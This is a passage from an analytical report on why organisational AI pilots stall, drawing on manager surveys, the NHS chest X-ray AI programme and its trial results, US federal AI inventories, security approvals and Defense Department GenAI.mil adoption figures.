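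Nearly nine in ten of these executives reported that AI had not affected productivity at their own firm over the previous three years, and more than nine in ten reported no effect on employment.

### What managers name as the obstacle

Of these surveys, only Madrona's asks managers directly why their pilots did not go further. Respondents could rank up to three reasons.

| Reason | In top three | Ranked first |
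|---|---|---|
| Integration with existing systems | 55% | 16% |
| Security, privacy or compliance requirements | 52% | 31% |
| Doubts about return on investment | 33% | 17% |
| Administrative friction in setting up | 31% | 5% |
| Too expensive, or a cheaper competitor | 30% | 9% |
| Did not work as promised | 27% | 10% |
| The firm's own data not ready | 20% | 7% |
| Firm built its own | 17% | 3% |

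Fu and colleagues present integration as the top reason pilots stop because slightly more respondents mentioned it. But 31 percent of respondents ranked security, privacy and compliance first, almost twice as many as ranked any other reason first. Among survey results on the single biggest obstacle, this is the strongest evidence that approvals stop pilots.

It also counts against the MIT report's diagnosis, since only 27 percent put a disappointing product in their top three. The respondents were buyers, who had no obvious reason to protect the vendors, though an investor in AI products would welcome the result. The two accounts may overlap, because the MIT report criticizes tools that do not adapt to their context, and a tool that cannot connect to a firm's systems has little context to adapt to.

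If each respondent's first-ranked reason explained all of that firm's lost pilots, security and compliance would account for about 31 percent of the losses, or about a fifth of all pilots, since roughly two-thirds were lost. This is a crude estimate from 150 people. It includes insecure products that reviewers were right to refuse, but not pilots that reviewers delayed and eventually passed.

Surveys find different obstacles depending on the questions asked. Deloitte's respondents named insufficient worker skills as the biggest barrier to fitting AI into existing work. When Deloitte asked which AI risks worried their organisations most, 73 percent chose data privacy or security and 50 percent chose legal, intellectual property or regulatory compliance. A manager can worry about privacy and still approve every project, so figures like these don't show that regulation is holding AI back, though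 writers sometimes use them as evidence that it is.

Deloitte Canada (2026) surveyed 300 senior leaders, who most often cited data quality (59 percent) and integration with older systems (51 percent) as barriers. Cost is a smaller problem. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs, including the fees AI providers charge per use, had limited their organisation's use of AI.

The differences make some sense if the obstacles change as a project advances. A firm deciding how to begin needs usable data and people who understand the tools. A firm about to connect a vendor's product to its customer records has to satisfy its security and privacy staff. Bain's survey fits this pattern. Most worries about generative AI, including those over expertise, accuracy and data, have eased slightly since 2023, but concern about security and privacy rose over the latest year, especially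 among companies that had moved from pilots to production. In the survey of 2,525 decision-makers, experienced firms also reported more compliance trouble than newcomers.

Integration is also hard to separate from approval. Deloitte says pilots stall because a small team can run one in a few months, on cleaned data in an isolated environment, while production requires connections to existing systems, security reviews, compliance checks, monitoring and maintenance, all at about the same time. It says a project that managers expected to take three months can take 18 if integration is complicated, but doesn't say how often this happens. If an engineer spends four of those months waiting for permission to connect to a database, a manager filling in Madrona's form could reasonably blame integration, security or administrative friction.

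Some of these delays follow from decisions managers made before the pilot began. A healthcare AI leader told Deloitte that people who start pilots often have no answer when asked how they would scale up a successful one. If nobody has budgeted for a security review, the review will look like the cause of the delay.

### In production but hardly used

A system that reaches production may still get little use. Deloitte's respondents reported that the share of workers with approved access to AI tools had grown in a year from under 40 percent to just under 60 percent. Among workers with access, fewer than 60 percent used the tools daily, about the same as the year before. By these figures, at most about 36 percent of all workers used approved AI every day.

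Even "daily" may overstate how much people use the tools, because one question a day is enough to count. The ActivTrak records cited in *Adoption Telemetry*, some of which follow more than 120,000 workers over successive quarters, suggest much lighter use than managers' estimates do. ActivTrak has a commercial interest in this finding, since it sells the monitoring software that companies would buy to investigate light use, but its figures come from logged behaviour. Executives' own use is also modest. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of them used AI in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours.

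The usual measures inside companies hide this. According to *Adoption Telemetry*, Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts someone as an active user after a single intentional action in 28 days. Microsoft also publishes a stricter classification, which labels people "habitual" if they used the assistant in at least nine of twelve weeks, and "power users" if they also averaged at least 15 actions a week. A company could therefore report that most of its staff are active users even if few are habitual ones.

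Time spent in a tool is also a flawed measure of its value, and it is becoming less reliable. An AI agent can work for an hour on an instruction that took a minute to type, so staff at a company that moves from chatbots to agents might spend less time in AI tools while the tools do more of the work. Low hours are better evidence of low value for chatbots and drafting assistants, which McKinsey's respondents still report scaling most often.

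Low use after deployment limits what faster approvals could achieve. If a firm approved every pilot within a week but its staff used the resulting tools for only 20 minutes a week, its conversion rate would improve but its output would stay much the same.

### Use without a pilot

Staff also use AI tools that their employers never piloted, bought or approved. Challapally and colleagues reported that workers at over 90 percent of the companies in their research regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40 percent of companies had bought an official subscription. Their funnel chart also shows that 40 percent of organisations had implemented a general chatbot, so the two figures may come from the same data.

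The 90 percent figure shows that unapproved use is present almost everywhere, but not how much of it there is. How striking the figure is depends on how many people the researchers asked at each company, which the report does not make clear. If they asked one person at each, nearly everyone they spoke to was using personal tools. If they asked fifty, a company where 5 percent of staff used them would have a 92 percent chance of being counted.

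Nearly two-thirds of the 300 leaders Deloitte Canada surveyed estimated that at least 11 percent of their organisation's AI activity took place outside approved or governed tools. In the same survey, 95 percent of the leaders were confident about compliance. Both answers are guesses about something staff have reason to hide, and leaders who think a tenth of the activity is out of their sight ought to be less sure that all of it follows the rules.

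Software teams can also bypass review. In interviews for Deloitte's January report, some leaders described finding AI models in production that had never had formal oversight or monitoring, and one discovered that their organisation had no clear list of the models it was running. Surveys that ask executives how many systems are in production will miss some of these models and even more of the use by individual employees, so adoption figures probably understate how far AI has spread and overstate how much of it has passed a review.

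Unapproved use complicates the claim that approvals are holding AI back. If a legal department takes nine months to clear a drafting assistant and half the lawyers use a personal chatbot in the meantime, the review delays the official tool, the security controls and the record of what staff are doing with client data, but it delays the use of AI for drafting much less. Staff can work around a review this way only when one person can do the task by copying text in and out of a chat window. An employee usually cannot connect a personal account to the payments system or the patient records. Those connections should bring the larger savings, and they are also what reviewers have the most power to refuse.

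## Chest-scan AI in English hospitals

The delays in one National Health Service (NHS) programme in England are much better documented than those reported in surveys. A survey can record that a manager blames compliance for a stalled pilot, but it rarely records how long the compliance work took or what else was happening at the time. In June 2023 NHS England, the service's national body, announced the AI Diagnostic Fund, £21 million to put AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans into hospitals, mainly to help find lung cancer. The tools were due to be working by December 2023. By November 2024 they were working in 24 of the 66 participating trusts, and by June 2025 in 43.

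A trust is an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals, and England has 124 acute trusts. The 66 trusts belonged to 12 imaging networks, which are regional groups of trusts that cooperate on radiology. (NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* page gives 64 trusts.) The hospitals wanted the tools, and the fund had removed one common obstacle. In *RCR response to the announcement of an AI Diagnostics Fund*, the president of the Royal College of Radiologists said that funding had been a major barrier to diagnostic AI. The delays that followed therefore show what can hold up a system after its funding is agreed.

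Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), studied ten of the networks between March and September 2024, looking closely at three of them and six of their trusts. They did 51 interviews and read 166 documents, including tender scores and safety assessments. They also observed 57 activities, mostly governance meetings, so they did not have to rely only on what managers remembered.

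One of the two missing networks stayed out because it was having serious trouble with the programme, so the study probably understates the difficulties. The interviewees were mostly people running the projects, so most of the evidence about the reviews comes from people who were waiting for them. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account, lists 11 network leads and nine radiologists among the interviewees, but only one procurement specialist and no lawyers or data-protection officers.

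### From tender to live use

Suppliers first had to get onto a national list of approved firms. They submitted evidence on cybersecurity, data protection, compliance with medical-device rules, prices and their ability to install the tool at several hospitals. Each firm completed this process once for the whole country.

Each network then assembled a panel to choose one tool for all its trusts. Panels usually included radiologists, radiographers (who take the X-rays and often report on them) and IT staff, and less often someone from finance or purchasing. Sixteen firms submitted tenders, and the ten networks received an average of 6.6 each. Members scored the tenders separately and then agreed on a winner. Quality counted for 40 to 80 percent of the marks and price for 20 to 50 percent. Some members said they lacked the knowledge to tell the products apart, and others complained of too much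 technical paperwork. Suppliers often drew diagrams of how their tool would connect without accounting for the local IT systems the network had described to them.

The panels chose two of the sixteen firms. One won six networks and the other won three, while the tenth network was still deciding. Hughes reported in *AI chest X-ray tool made available to radiologists* (May 2024) that six networks had picked Annalise.ai.

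After the national programme approved the choice, the next step was contracts. An imaging network cannot sign on behalf of its trusts, because each trust is a separate organisation. In some networks a lead trust signed a contract that the others agreed to adopt, while elsewhere every trust completed its own.

The remaining work fell mainly on individual trusts. They had to connect the tool to the system that stores scans and the one that manages radiology appointments and reports, get approval from their own data-protection and patient-safety reviewers, and train staff. They also had to supply figures on how their service performed before they introduced the AI, because NHS England would not release the money without them. Seven networks had difficulty producing these figures quickly. Some trusts then ran the tool in "shadow mode", in which it processed real scans without affecting anyone's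 care.

A trust counted as "live" may be using the AI on only some of its X-rays. According to Phillips, in *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*, the Royal Surrey trust started with patients referred by family doctors in September 2024 and added its emergency department in March 2025. It would have counted as live during the six months in between.

### The planned and actual dates

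The plan was to choose suppliers in October 2023, sign contracts in November and start using the tools in December. The three networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied in depth took much longer.

| Contracts signed | Months behind plan | Trusts went live | Months behind plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 4 | September–December 2024 | 9–12 |
| May 2024 | 6 | July–December 2024 | 7–12 |
| September 2024 | 10 | January 2025 | 13 |

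The planners had allowed about a month between signing and going live, but it took between two and nine months. Signing early did not help much. The network that signed in March had its first trust live in September, two months later than the network that signed in May.

In the networks that signed contracts in May and September, at least half of the final delay had built up before signing. In the network that signed in March, most of the delay came after signing, while the trusts were dealing with IT, safety and data protection.

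The programme was late partly because the plan gave dozens of organisations six months to buy and install a product that few of them had bought before. Trusts in the three networks went live 13 to 19 months after the June 2023 announcement. That is towards the slow end of the two to eighteen months that the MIT report found in public procurement records, though that range is measured from a later point, the request for proposals. Under a plan that allowed a year, the same programme would have looked only slightly late.

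The programme is also a real example of the snapshot error. Among the same 66 trusts, its conversion rate rose from 36 percent in November 2024, close to the rates in the surveys of companies, to 65 percent seven months later.

### Where the months went

Ramsay and colleagues describe several causes of delay, which are partly approvals and partly ordinary work.

| Cause | What happened | Was it an approval? |
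|---|---|---|
| Supplier challenges | All the networks had queries from losing bidders. Some bidders alleged bias, and there were legal challenges | Partly, since it came from the rules on public purchasing |
| Separate contracting | In some networks every trust completed its own contract | Yes, repeated at each trust |
| Local governance | Trusts used different forms and committees, and some committees seldom met | Yes, repeated at each trust |
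| IT integration | Most networks had to connect the tool separately at each trust | No |
| Busy staff | Clinicians did the project work on top of their jobs, partly during winter | No, but it slowed the approvals too |

Ramsay and colleagues give a duration only for contracting, which they say delayed the next stage by "several weeks". The three networks missed the signing date by far more, four to ten months. Challenges from losing bidders probably account for some of the rest, since the networks often discussed them at their weekly national meetings. Assembling panels and reading tenders probably also added to the delay, because this work took longer than the timetable allowed.

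Local governance is the clearest case of avoidable delay. Trusts across the country were each reviewing a product from one of the same two suppliers, but many were unwilling or unable to process forms that did not follow their own template, so a network could not prepare one set of documents for all its trusts. Where a committee met rarely, a finished document could wait until the next meeting. At one trust, the official responsible for clinical safety reviewed the hazard documents during an extended project meeting, which led to faster approval, mostly by reducing waiting time.

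Some of this repetition was useful. During its safety assessment, one hospital questioned how it would know that everyone using the AI had been trained, because staff did not have individual access to the scan system. It decided to keep a training log, but recognised that this would be much harder in an emergency department, where more people use the system and they change more often. A national reviewer could check the product's accuracy and security but would probably have missed this problem, because it came from how one hospital managed its logins. There is a good case for assessing the product's data protection once and leaving each hospital to assess how its staff will use the product.

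IT work caused delays that changing the approvals would not have removed. One network already had all its trusts on the same systems, so it could set up the AI for all of them at once. Another took the opportunity to move its trusts to a shared system for storing scans, which delayed the AI but should make the next tool easier to install.

The shortage of staff slowed everything else. Some trusts had a dedicated project manager to arrange meetings and chase signatures. Elsewhere, clinicians or IT staff did this work. In Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the evaluators, Kevin Herbert said that using non-specialists had sometimes delayed the start.

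Researchers cannot tell from the programme how much sooner the tools would have gone live with fewer approvals, because every trust went through the approvals and there was no comparison group. The steps also overlapped. If connecting the tool takes four months and the safety approval takes three months alongside it, abolishing the approval saves no time. To work out the time saved, researchers would need the start and end dates of each step at each trust, but the evaluation has published dates only for contracts and live use.

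Comparing networks does not show how much of the delay approvals caused, since networks with lighter contracting or common IT may also have been better run. More established networks, for instance, found it easier to recruit suitable panel members. The evidence supports only that approvals caused part of a delay of roughly a year, and that some of that part came from repeating the same review. The problems Ramsay and colleagues describe at the approval stages are waiting and duplication, so approvals postponed systems rather than stopping them.

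Nuffield Trust's *Mixed-method evaluation of implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2024) suggested simplifying the governance process and considering national procurement. Ten panels chose the same two firms, which is a good argument for buying nationally. With a single national tender, though, a losing bidder could delay every hospital at once, and the whole service could come to depend on one company. One site in the evaluation had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt. The choice of tool also matters. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* describes a 2026 comparison in which commercial products often flagged different patients, and some found more tumours than radiologists did but raised many more false alarms.

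### What the hospitals were waiting for

Whether the delay harmed patients depends on how much the tools help them. Eight of the ten networks planned to use AI for prioritisation, moving suspicious scans up the queue so that a person reads them sooner. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial, was testing this use at five English trusts while the networks were still buying their tools.

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, randomised days rather than patients. On some days, the AI notified radiology staff of abnormal X-rays so that they could report on them immediately. Staff reading the X-rays could see the AI's markings on all days, so the trial compared two ways of using AI rather than AI with no AI. It ran from July 2023 to December 2024, and the analysis covers 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and 558 people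 diagnosed with lung cancer.

| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the time to the report changed by a statistically significant amount. The estimate for time to diagnosis is based on the 558 cancers rather than all the X-rays, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 17 percent faster to 16 percent slower, or about a week either way. The interval for time to CT is narrower, from 7 percent faster to 2 percent slower. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the original X-ray, but among those done within 14 days, the median time was eight days in both groups.

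AuntMinnieEurope's *Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing* reported interim results in which the median time to CT was 27 days with prioritisation and 32 without it. This difference disappeared in the full data, so a health service that had bought the AI because of the interim figures would have been wrong about its main benefit.

The likely explanation is that prioritisation saved only 13 hours at the start of a process that takes six weeks. Patients then joined the same queue for a CT scan, and in April 2025 the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days. In an earlier and much smaller study, some of the same researchers had radiographers report on X-rays immediately and send patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That study changed what happened after the X-ray, but UCLH (2026), the London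 hospital trust that led LungIMPACT, points out that LungIMPACT left the usual care pathway unchanged.

Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not include prioritisation when using AI on X-rays from family doctors. They tested only one product, but most of the cancers were in X-rays it had marked as abnormal, so a more accurate product would probably not have changed the result much. If they are right, a year's delay in introducing prioritisation meant that patients waited about half a day longer for a report, which matters to anxious patients but did not measurably delay their diagnosis. The trial did not cover emergency departments, where a few hours can matter more.

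The second phase of the evaluation, published in March 2026, looked at the tools in use. In the Nuffield Trust interview, Chris Sherlaw-Johnson said that the AI had prioritised about 90 percent of the images highly suspicious for cancer, where the team could measure it. Sherlaw-Johnson also said that staff were more likely to report on these images within 24 hours than on less urgent ones. More patients went on to follow-up at some trusts and fewer at others, and the evaluators could not say why. Staff and patients were generally positive about the tools.

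Herbert's economic analysis found that AI cost less overall and gave slightly better health outcomes than in the period just before it was introduced. The gain in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of life in full health, was "negligible", and some trusts had not recorded all their costs. The comparison is also weak because other things were changing at the same time. Ramsay and colleagues found that some networks had introduced new reporting codes or reorganised their reporting services, and that some of these changes were reducing backlogs before the AI was switched on.

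The delay could have done more harm if AI finds cancers that people miss. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, December 2026) reports on a multinational study in which AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine X-rays found 209 undiagnosed lung cancers, or about four in every 10,000 X-rays. Hospitals and clinics in England take more than 7 million chest X-rays a year. If the 66 trusts take a proportionate share, AI would find about 1,500 such cancers a year there at the same rate, and a year's delay would have postponed the chance to find them.

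That is probably far too high an estimate of the harm, because staff may not act on what the tool finds. In LungIMPACT, 53 of the 558 people with lung cancer had an X-ray that the AI marked as abnormal and the radiology report called normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal. But the people writing those reports could already see the AI's markings. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the reporter had definitely made a mistake, and the AI may have been reacting to something other than the cancer.

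The AI raises too many false alarms for hospitals to simply follow it every time. It disagreed with the radiology report on 30 percent of X-rays. When experts reviewed these disagreements, they judged 1,306 of its warnings about nodules (small spots on the lung) to be correct and 5,783 to be false. They found something that needed action in 4,994 of the 26,505 X-rays they reviewed, or 19 percent. The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which appears to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

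### Every trust by 2029

In June 2026, three months after the trial and the evaluation were published, the government announced £20 million to extend chest X-ray AI to every trust in England by 2029. The announcement, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, calls the technology "proven". It does not mention the trial, and the benefits it cites are hard to reconcile with the trial's results.

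The main claim is that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight days previously "for the most complex cases". LBC, a British radio broadcaster, reported that the figures came from 25 trusts. It is unclear from the wording whether both numbers refer to complex cases. If only the eight does, the two numbers cover different kinds of scan. Even if both do, this is a before-and-after comparison of the same service, with the weakness described above. In LungIMPACT, the median report took under two days without any prioritisation, so prioritisation is unlikely to save a typical patient four days.

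Other before-and-after studies have the same problem. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish hospital where the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after it introduced AI. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the process, so nobody could say how much of the improvement was due to the AI.

The government also says that AI has given more than 4 million patients a faster diagnosis or all-clear. The 66 trusts probably take 3 to 4 million chest X-rays a year, and most trusts had been using the tools for one to two years. Counting nearly everyone whose X-ray the AI processed, whether or not they got their result sooner, would therefore give about 4 million.

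There is still a reasonable case for the expansion. The funding is about £345,000 for each of the 58 trusts outside the original programme, a small sum for a hospital trust. Staff like having a second reader, and detection may be the main benefit. But much of the gain depends on what happens after the X-ray. Sherlaw-Johnson said results were better in trusts without major shortages of CT capacity, and Cancer Research UK's chief executive warned in the announcement that faster diagnosis also requires enough staff and well-designed pathways. The Department of Health and Social Care's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (November 2026) credited 125 more scanners, along with AI, with helping to deliver a million extra scans a year. If CT capacity is the bottleneck, the scanners could do more than the AI to shorten the wait for a diagnosis.

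None of the approval checks in the original programme required evidence that the tool would speed up diagnosis. Reviewers checked security, data protection, safety and price, so a product could pass without improving care. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, had found too little evidence to recommend these tools and asked only for careful evaluation. The NHS spent more than a year on approvals and installation. A separate trial examined whether the tools sped up diagnosis, the question that mattered most to patients, but it reported after most of the hospitals had started using them.

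The new timetable is more realistic than the old one. It gives the remaining half of England's trusts about three years. The first half were given six months and took two years to get 43 of 66 running. A rollout this gradual would also let the NHS compare trusts that have the AI with similar ones still waiting for it, especially if the NHS chose the order by lottery. That would require hospitals to measure their own results, and Sherlaw-Johnson said he was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to do so. The original funding was apparently awarded without considering whether sites could monitor the tools.

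## AI projects in US federal agencies

US federal agencies publish much less about each AI project than is available on the English hospital programme, but they cover far more projects in the yearly lists of AI uses that OMB requires. The 2025 list has 3,611 entries, of which 1,040 are in operation and 1,919 are still being developed, purchased or piloted. Officials compiling the list have to describe particular systems, so it is a better guide than a survey to how many projects exist. However, a project's stage doesn't explain why it hasn't advanced. An entry marked "pilot" could be waiting for a security review or for money, or there could be no particular reason.

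### The count by stage

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* rebuilt the totals from the data file that OMB publishes.

| Stage | Uses | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| No stage given | 338 | 9% |

According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), OMB's headline was that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 uses. The pilot and deployed rows add up to only 1,480. The difference of 338 is exactly the number of entries with no stage, so OMB seems to have subtracted the pre-deployment and retired uses from the total and counted the entries with no stage as deployed or piloted.

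The 70 percent obtained by dividing 1,040 by 1,480 is not the share of federal pilots that reach production, because systems in operation stay on the list for years and pilots do not. If an agency starts 100 one-year pilots every year, and 25 of them go into operation and run for four years, its inventory in a typical year will show 100 pilots and 100 systems in operation. Dividing those 100 systems by all 200 entries gives 50 percent, twice the true conversion rate of 25 percent.

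The retired row is more informative, because under OMB's rules a retired use stays on the list for only one year. The 2024 list had about 2,100 entries, so agencies retired about 15 percent of them within a year. The share could be higher, because agencies may have dropped some entries without marking them retired. The totals don't separate failed pilots from old systems that were no longer needed.

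### Following projects from one year to the next

The reported growth in federal AI uses from 2024 to 2025 depends on which 2024 count is used. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) cites OMB's figure of a 105 percent increase, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69 percent increase, from a larger and apparently later count of the 2024 uses.

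Even 69 percent overstates the growth in AI. NASA went from listing 18 uses to listing 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to list research and development projects that it previously left out. Without NASA in either year, the increase is about 50 percent. The spokeswoman also said that most of NASA's AI systems were still in research, so NASA alone probably accounts for between a seventh and a quarter of all pre-deployment entries, which makes the federal backlog look larger than it is.

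Measuring a conversion rate requires finding out what happened to the pilots on the 2024 list. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name, about half of the 2024 list. The other half may have changed names, merged or disappeared. Some agencies do not give their projects the permanent identifiers that OMB requires, and OMB left the identifiers out of the combined lists for 2023 and 2024. Brookings used its matches to study risk labels and did not publish how many of the pilots had gone into operation. A rate based on the matched half would probably be too high, because projects that keep their names for a year are more likely to be established.

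Federal AI projects that involve contractors may be more likely to survive. About 1,600 entries in the 2025 list state who developed the system. Contractors had a part in 72 percent of the deployed systems, but in only about half of those not yet deployed. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the odds of being in operation would be about two and a half times as high for a project with a contractor as for one built entirely in-house. This fits the MIT report's doubtful finding that bought tools do better than internal builds. Brookings suggests another explanation: agencies have become more able to build systems themselves, so their newer projects are more often in-house and haven't had time to finish. Because the list records projects of different ages at a single moment, this could account for the whole gap.

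### What the inventories leave out

The largest omission from the lists is the Defense Department, which is exempt along with parts of the intelligence community. Civilian agencies may leave out national security uses and most basic research. According to Brookings, the lists also do not account for AI that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, deployed in 2025.

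The remaining entries are inconsistent because some offices listed ordinary statistical software as AI, occasionally more than once, and others did not. Five large agencies account for over half of all entries. Large agencies averaged 211 uses each in 2025, midsize ones 48 and small ones five. A single entry can be a chatbot for 10,000 people or a script that one analyst runs, so the number of entries doesn't measure how much work AI is doing.

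### Security authorisation and FedRAMP

A senior official must sign an authorisation to operate (ATO) before any information system may run in a federal agency. The project team first rates how much harm a breach would cause and installs security controls to match. An assessor tests the controls, and the official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The assessment describes the system at one moment, and a major change typically triggers another assessment.

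Most new AI tools run on a supplier's computers, so they need a second approval. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services for the whole government. The supplier assembles a large package of evidence once, and agencies can reuse the result when they authorise their own use of the service. The traditional route requires an agency to sponsor the supplier, so a new company has to find officials willing to do a lot of work for a product they cannot yet use. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, aims to be faster. It does not require a sponsor or expect suppliers to build a separate version of the product for government.

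Companies and other respondents told the White House that both approvals suit software that rarely changes, whereas AI models change often. If a review takes six months and the supplier releases a new model every four months, the agency will always be using an old one. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said the usual complaint is that purchasing and security take so long that agencies only ever get outdated technology.

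Brookings reports the complaints about ATOs and FedRAMP without giving a duration or a cost for either. It does give times for two lesser-known obstacles, the Paperwork Reduction Act and the budget cycle. Under the Act, an agency needs OMB's approval before it can put some surveys and forms to the public, and approval takes six to nine months. A team that wants structured feedback from benefit claimants on a chatbot could therefore wait longer for approval than the pilot itself lasts. Agencies also start to prepare their budgets a year and a half before the financial year begins. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal IT, exists partly to get around this delay and has put $51 million into AI projects. But applicants have to write detailed multi-year plans and generally have to repay the money.

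The best evidence on the security approvals comes from the Defense Department, which added several products to its GenAI.mil platform at different times. Google's Gemini went live on 9 December 2025. Google Cloud (2025) described the service as already authorised at FedRAMP's High level and at the department's Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Officials said then that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. In June 2026, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported that ChatGPT would debut in early July. It arrived on 31 August, "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026). Grok joined on the same day.

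ChatGPT and Grok came nearly nine months after Gemini, although the buyer, platform and users were the same. Gemini already had its authorisations, which probably explains much of the gap. Other factors may also have contributed, since the department was renegotiating contract terms with AI suppliers in early 2026 and OpenAI was adapting its product to military work.

### The two White House memoranda

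OMB issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, contains the rules described earlier on high-impact uses and pilots. M-25-22, on how agencies buy AI, directs them to avoid depending on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent.

The memoranda changed less than their political presentation suggested. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, but Brookings found that OMB kept many of the structures built under it, including the chief AI officers and the inventories. M-25-22 applies only to contracts put out to tender from about October 2025, so the 2025 inventory can show very little of its effect. Neither memorandum changes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for government contracts, which respondents to the White House also named as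 a source of delay.

OMB and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, have also tried to remove some of the work that agencies duplicate. Through the OneGov programme, GSA agrees software prices once so that each agency doesn't have to negotiate the same contract. The shared USAi platform lets agencies try AI models without each setting up its own platform. Evaluators proposed a similar remedy for the English hospital programme. This approach should help small agencies most.

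### The extra checks for high-impact uses

Agencies marked 445 uses, or 12 percent, as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of them and the Justice Department 114. Each high-impact use is supposed to have a set of safeguards, and the inventory has a separate question for each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
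| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Way to appeal a decision | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information, so the blank entries cannot all belong to systems still in development. Agencies had either done the checks without reporting them or were running the systems without doing the checks, and in both cases the checks had not kept the systems out of use.

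The requirements for high-impact uses were due to become stricter in April 2026, when agencies had to make those uses comply or stop them. FedScoop reported that several agencies edited their inventories around that time, with some adding detail and some removing the high-impact label. It did not mention any agency switching off a system.

The easiest way for an agency to avoid these requirements is to remove the high-impact label, and the rules leave room for that. Officials can often argue that the AI's output is not a "principal basis" for a decision, since it usually informs a person who decides. Agencies put 110 uses in a category for systems that look high-impact but, in the agency's view, are not. Immigration and Customs Enforcement placed uses in that category when the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, called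 its uses high-impact even though it noted that the output was not the sole basis. Among the uses that Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, most, 175, kept their high-risk status, 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and eight gained it.

The extra checks probably explain few of the stalled federal projects. They may instead have kept officials who expected burdensome paperwork from proposing some projects at all, and no inventory could include those projects.

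### Staff, money and caution

In a 2025 report on generative AI by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, officials at selected agencies described trouble complying with existing federal policies, a lack of technical resources and budget, and difficulty keeping their own rules on acceptable use up to date. A separate GAO report, summarised by Brookings, found that guidance from the Office of Management and Budget does not fully address the privacy risks of AI. Each agency's privacy staff must therefore decide how to handle those risks themselves, and some will take a long time or reject projects to be safe.

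Brookings, which also interviewed technologists at eight agencies, put more weight on people. Of the 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016, about 1,600 mentioned AI. Agencies advertised 318 such jobs in 2024, but 160 full-time ones between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The job cuts of early 2025 may also have removed many of the specialists the previous administration had just hired, because recent recruits are the easiest to dismiss. Several technologists who had got a pilot into wide use credited a supervisor who explicitly allowed them to experiment.

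Staff shortages also weaken the approvals, because people have to do the reviews. In Will (2026), *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, an IT official at the Agriculture Department says cuts have made human review of AI untenable. Only four of the department's 162 listed AI uses are high-impact, the category with the strictest rules, so the problem evidently extends beyond those systems. If an agency approves a system on condition that a person checks its output, and then loses the staff to do so, it has to stop using the system or stop meeting the condition.

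### GenAI.mil, a rollout without a pilot

The Defense Department took the opposite approach with general chatbots. On 9 December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives about 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. The department chose the supplier and settled the security authorisation centrally, instead of asking each command to run its own trial, and offered everyone free training. By February, five of the six military branches had adopted GenAI.mil in place of their older systems. The exception was the Coast Guard, which belongs to a different department.

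Officials and reporters have published a string of user numbers.

| Date | Number | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 80,000 | People in the department using generative AI |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million | Unique users so far |
| May 2026 | 1.3 million | Users, with 57 million prompts |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | "Daily users" |
| September 2026 | 1.7 million | People who have used it |
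| September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

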